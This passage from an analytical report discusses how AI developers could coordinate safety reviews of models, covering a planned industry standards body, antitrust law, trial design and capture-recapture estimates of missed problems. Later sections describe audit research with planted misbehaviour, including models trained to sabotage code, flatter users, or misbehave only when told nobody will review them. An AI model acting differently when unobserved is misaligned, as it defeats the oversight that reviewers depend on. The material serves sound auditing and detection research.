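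Flaws often transfer from one system to another. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. A developer that learned of a flaw through the center could check its own models for it without using a review slot to rediscover it.

The center wouldn't stop developers from choosing the same models to review, because reports arrive only after a review finds something. It could do more if developers also reported which models they were reviewing and which reviews had found nothing. Longpre and Appel also want companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, since some terms of service, read broadly, could forbid the testing. Developers who review a rival's closed model would probably want the same promise.

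### The planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could take on some of this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working together on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

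The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

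The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said how it would enforce any of this. Certification may reduce overlap the most, because a developer that trusts certified auditors has less reason to repeat their reviews. The drug agreement suggests that such trust would take time to build.

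The founders haven't decided whether the body should test models itself. Some members of the working group think that CAISI, the US government's testing center, lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests, and want to add to the tests it already runs, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report. How the two bodies would divide the work is still open. The think tank CEPA notes that the US government has also had a classified benchmarking process since June.

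Some overlap with government testing could be useful, because a second test by a different method can catch what the first missed. But it would be wasteful for developers and the government to run similar tests on the same few famous models while hundreds of other releases went untested. Such duplication is harder to avoid when results are classified, because a public register couldn't show developers what the government had already examined.

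The body would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. This would bring the industry closer to a shared score than any current arrangement does. But according to 李, Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if their models become capable enough. Developers are most likely to repeat each other's reviews of open-weight models, so the first round might do little to reduce the most important overlap.

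Competitors have objected to the founders' role. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. A small company might reasonably worry about its largest rivals choosing the tests and certifying the people who run them.

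Outside evaluators wouldn't necessarily solve this. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. METR, one of the groups under criticism, says it takes no funding from those companies. The field is small, so the people with the most experience testing advanced models have often worked for a developer or may do so later.

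### Competition law

Developers who divide up safety reviews are making an agreement with competitors, so they need to consider competition law. In the United States, agreements to fix prices or share out customers are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their effects on competition. Splitting a list of models to review doesn't share out customers, so courts would probably judge it by the rule of reason.

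The details could still cause trouble. A register of planned reviews might reveal which models a company intends to use in its products. If developers reviewed a small rival's model and then all agreed not to use it, the rival could call that a boycott. An agreement to cap each developer at ten reviews would limit their safety work, so any quota should be a minimum.

Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

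The current debate is about coordination much more restrictive than dividing up reviews. In September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported on an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow down AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defense bill.

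Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

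Developers may not need an antitrust exemption to divide reviews. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is riskier than dividing reviews. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers aren't a survey of the profession.

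One of them thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety within the current rules. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several recommended asking the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, and one stressed that the replies should be prompt. In a business review letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

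Such a request would be easier to assess if it concerned a register rather than a body with broad powers. The developers could describe exactly what they would disclose and who could see it. They could also promise that membership would be open, that anyone could review any model independently, and that each company would decide for itself how to respond to a finding. An independent host that publishes only counts would share the least commercial information. If the developers also assigned reviews or certified auditors, they would have to explain how to keep the largest companies from using those powers against smaller ones.

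## How to run and judge a trial

Nobody appears to have tested any of these procedures with AI developers. A trial could compare three arrangements: developers choose models independently, developers choose after seeing how many others have chosen each model, and an organizer assigns the models. One round would show how much the reviews overlap. It would take many more reviews to find out whether less overlap means more detections.

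### Setting up the three pools

Suppose four developers have 600 models to choose from, each with a shared safety score. The organizer ranks the models by score, divides the ranked list into groups of three, and randomly assigns one model from each group to each of three pools. Each pool then has 200 models and nearly the same spread of scores. Models built on the same base model should stay in one pool, even if this makes the pools slightly less equal, because a developer that finds a flaw in one of them will know where to look in the others.

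Each developer has ten slots in every pool and can't move slots between pools. In the first pool, the developers choose privately. In the second, they see the counts and can change their plans, one at a time, until a deadline. In the third, the organizer divides the top 40 models between them by lot.

All four developers work in all three pools, so no pool gets better reviewers than another. But a developer that sees which models its competitors like in the second pool could avoid similar ones in the first. The developers should therefore submit their choices for the first pool before they see any counts.

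The organizer also has to record every choice before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a developer could switch to a model where a competitor had just found a problem, or quietly drop a review that was finding nothing. The rules for publishing findings should be the same in all three pools, because they affect what a developer gains from a review. Even then, developers who know somebody is measuring overlap may avoid it more than usual.

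With more developers, the trial could adapt a design from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The paper proposes introducing software for routine checks to teams in a random order, to test whether people then lose their own checking skills. In this trial, several groups of developers could all start by choosing independently, then switch to visible counts at different, randomly chosen times. The analysis would have to allow for changes over time, since models and tests would improve during the trial.

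### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Different models with at least one finished review |
| Average overlap | Finished reviews divided by coverage |
| Confirmed problems per slot | Different models confirmed as unsafe, divided by slots |
| Severity-weighted detections | The same models, each weighted by the damage its problem could do |
| Time to first review | Days from the release of the scores to the end of a model's first review |

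Judging a trial by coverage alone would reward shallow reviews. Suppose a developer has 480 hours. It could spend 48 hours on each of ten models that score 0.6 on average and find half of the serious problems, which gives 3 expected detections. Or it could spend 12 hours on each of 40 models that score 0.3 on average and find a tenth of the problems, which gives 1.2 expected detections. The second plan would cover four times as many models but find 60% fewer unsafe ones. The trial therefore needs a minimum time per review, and the organizer should log reviewers' hours and access.

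The average time to first review can also mislead, because it leaves out models that nobody reviews. A pool where developers quickly reviewed ten models and ignored the rest would have an excellent average. A better measure would be the share of the top 40 models with a finished review at the end of each week.

Combining several measures has a precedent. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, their severity, how many threat categories they cover and whether they can be reproduced. Experts check a sample of the findings to estimate how many are false alarms.

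A panel that doesn't know which pool a model came from should confirm the findings and set the severity weights. A second AI system is a poor substitute for the panel. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a model rechecked 40 verdicts on AI code reviews and agreed with all of them, but cautions that two models can make the same mistake and that 40 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of about 7%. The sample also left rejected findings largely unchecked, so the panel should recheck some of those too.

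### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If every model got only one review, the organizer would know how many unsafe models the developers found but not how many they missed. Repeating some reviews sometimes catches a missed problem, and it also lets the organizer estimate how many unsafe models were missed. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

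Suppose Lab A and Lab B review the same models without seeing each other's results. Lab A confirms 12 unsafe models and Lab B confirms 10, with 8 on both lists. Together the labs have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 unsafe models.

Lab B found 8 of Lab A's 12 models. If it is just as likely to find a model that Lab A missed, its detection probability is about 8/12, or 0.67. By the same reasoning, Lab A's is 8/10, or 0.80. Lab B's 10 models should then be about two-thirds of all the unsafe ones, so the total is about 15:

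12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

One unsafe model is therefore still undetected. This agrees with the detection probabilities, since both labs miss a given unsafe model with probability 0.20 × 0.33, or about 0.067, and 15 × 0.067 is about 1.

Chapman's version of the formula for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 14.9. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 12.6 to 17.2. The labs have already found 14, so the plausible range is 14 to 17.

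All this assumes the labs' misses are independent. Suppose ten more of the models they reviewed are unsafe in a way that neither lab's tests can detect. The two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 25 and the real detection probabilities are 0.48 and 0.40.

The estimate can be too low even without a complete blind spot. If each lab finds 90% of ten easy problems and 20% of ten hard ones, each finds 11 on average, and about 8.5 of those are the same. The estimate is then about 14, but the true total is 20.

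Labs that specialize cause the opposite error. Suppose ten models have one kind of problem and ten have another. Lab A finds 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and Lab B does the reverse. Each lab finds ten, but they have only about 3.2 in common, so the estimate is about 31 instead of 20. Using a different method for the second review therefore helps find more problems but makes it harder to estimate how many are left. I would not give up the extra detections for a better estimate.

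False alarms also distort the estimate. If two of the four models that only Lab A reported were safe, the estimate should have been 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5 instead of 15. Ecologists have the same problem when they misidentify animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links within a computer-checked proof, likens a text-matching program's false matches to "ghost individuals" in an animal count.

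The organizer should choose models for second reviews at random from those already reviewed. Models that two developers both pick for themselves are likely to be the most suspicious, and their problems may be unusually easy to find. Collecting enough second reviews would be slow. If 30% of the reviewed models are unsafe, the labs in the example would need to review 50 models each to encounter 15 unsafe ones. If the organizer added eight slots per round to the assigned pool for second reviews, and left them out of the comparison between pools, reaching 50 models would take about six rounds.

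### How the method performed in software inspection

Software companies have people read designs and code to look for defects before release. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture–recapture to these inspections in 1992 and applied it to 13 review sessions. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they were presumably also unaware of the defects that the estimates left out.

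*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a better test, which used inspections by NASA professionals of documents with 15 to 29 known defects. For teams of two, the basic formula's median error was −45%, so it would typically estimate 11 defects in a document that had 20. None of the formulas tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Scaling up the two-person estimates to correct the typical error didn't solve the problem, because it also tripled their variance.

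Differences in difficulty may explain much of this. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, two equally good inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The median error of Chapman's formula was zero when every defect was easy, −27% when a third were hard, and −53% when two-thirds were hard.

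In that last case, the inspectors found about 12 of the 30 defects on average, and the typical estimate was a total of 14, so the inspection looked nearly complete. El-Emam and Laitenberger also tested a rule that called for another inspection if the first had found less than 57% of the defects. The estimate led to the right decision in only 2% of these simulations. They still recommended Chapman's formula for pairs of inspectors because it was better than never inspecting again in most of the conditions they simulated.

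The errors can go in either direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used natural defects in real requirements documents from a university course, and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, also reported little experience of using the method in practice.

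Two developers who use similar methods should therefore treat the estimate of how many unsafe models they missed as a probable minimum. They should look again if the estimate is high, but an estimate of only one shouldn't reassure them much. Four reviews per model would give a better estimate, but ten models would then use up all 40 slots in a pool.

### Planting unsafe models

The organizer can count shared misses directly by hiding models with known problems in the pools. Suppose Lab A misses 20% of problems and Lab B misses 33%, and both review the same 30 planted models. If their misses are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If Lab B misses everything Lab A misses, they have six in common. The range can be proportionally wider for better reviewers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calculates that two AI systems with error rates of 10%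 and 5% are wrong together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they aren't.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared how well AI reviewers detected errors planted in real scientific papers. The correlation between what two reviewers detected ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For two of the best systems it was 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers, so a second review by the other system would be especially useful for those errors.

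Planted cases measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of problem that were planted. A reviewer who finds 80% of models trained to flatter users may still miss most models that sabotage code. Planted problems can also be easier to find than natural ones of the same kind. In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in software and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of real errors. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and colleagues later objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If testers find 80% of the planted errors and 12 real ones, Mills's method gives an estimate of 15 real errors in total. If testers are only half as likely to find a real error as a planted one, the estimate should be 30.

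How a problem is planted also affects how often it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their AuditBench models on documents describing a behavior and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. With the best set of tools, their agent identified the behavior in about 85% of audits of the document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for the conversation-trained models. A trial should use both training methods and report the results for each separately.

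The organizer must also check that the model shows the planted problem. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set criteria in advance and selected seven of the smaller AuditBench models that displayed their planted behavior clearly enough compared with the original model. Without this check, an organizer might blame the reviewers for missing problems that were barely present.

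Kane and colleagues also trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, along with a clean twin of each. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models from their twins. Retraining a small part of every model, twins included, on examples of the bad behavior did distinguish them, because the models that already had the behavior learned it faster. Reviewers can use this method only if they suspect a particular behavior, but the results suggest that detection rates could depend heavily on whether the trial lets reviewers retrain models.

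Clean twins would also be useful in the trial, because without them a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Gan and Gan recommend a standard index that combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate. For a reviewer who detects half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, the index is 1.6, with a standard error of about 0.25 if the test has 100 faulty and 100 clean cases. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 would reduce the standard error to 0.16. Few developers could review that many models in depth, so the trial would give only a rough idea of each developer's ability.

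### How many reviews the trial would need

Suppose developers who choose independently find six unsafe models per round, and developers with assigned models find nine. Luck typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(6 + 9), or 3.9, which is more than the real difference of three. If *a* and *b* are the expected numbers per round, the number of rounds needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

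7.84 × (*a* + *b*)/(*a* − *b*)².

| Found per round, independent choice | Found per round, assigned models | Rounds needed | Reviews in the two pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 320 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 1,040 |
| 6 | 7 | 102 | 8,160 |

At 48 hours each, 1,040 reviews would take one person about 25 years, and adding the pool with visible counts would increase that by half. The trial is therefore realistic only if spreading makes a large difference or the reviews take much less time.

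The formula treats each finding as a separate event. If unsafe models came in families of four with the same flaw, and developers found either all four or none, the trial would need 52 rounds instead of 13. Researchers can easily overlook this clustering. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports in its full title that correcting for clusters "killed" its own result about planted defects. Planting unsafe models would raise the counts and shorten the trial, but the outcome would then depend partly on how high those models scored. If most of them were near the top of the list, spreading would look worse than it is.

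### What would count against spreading

A single round of the developers' choices would be informative. If they covered 12 models when choosing independently and 35 when they could see the counts, seeing the counts probably caused the increase. If they covered 35 when choosing independently, they would have little reason to set up a register.

It is harder to tell whether spreading finds more unsafe models, and the developers should agree in advance on the smallest gain that would justify the trouble. Suppose they choose 50%. If each pool yields six unsafe models in the first round, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus seven, so spreading could still more than double the number found. If each has yielded 78 after 13 rounds, the interval is about plus or minus 24, or 31% of 78, which would rule out a 50% gain and count against spreading. It would also count against spreading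 if it found more unsafe models but a lower severity-weighted total. This could happen if a second review of a high-scored model would have caught a much more dangerous problem.

Spreading reviews across more models would replace some second reviews of high-scored models with first reviews of models further down the list. The developers could also compare how often each kind of review uncovers a new problem. If second reviews did so 20% of the time and first reviews only 10% of the time, the developers should move some review slots back to the top of the list. They would need about 200 reviews of each kind to tell those two rates apart.
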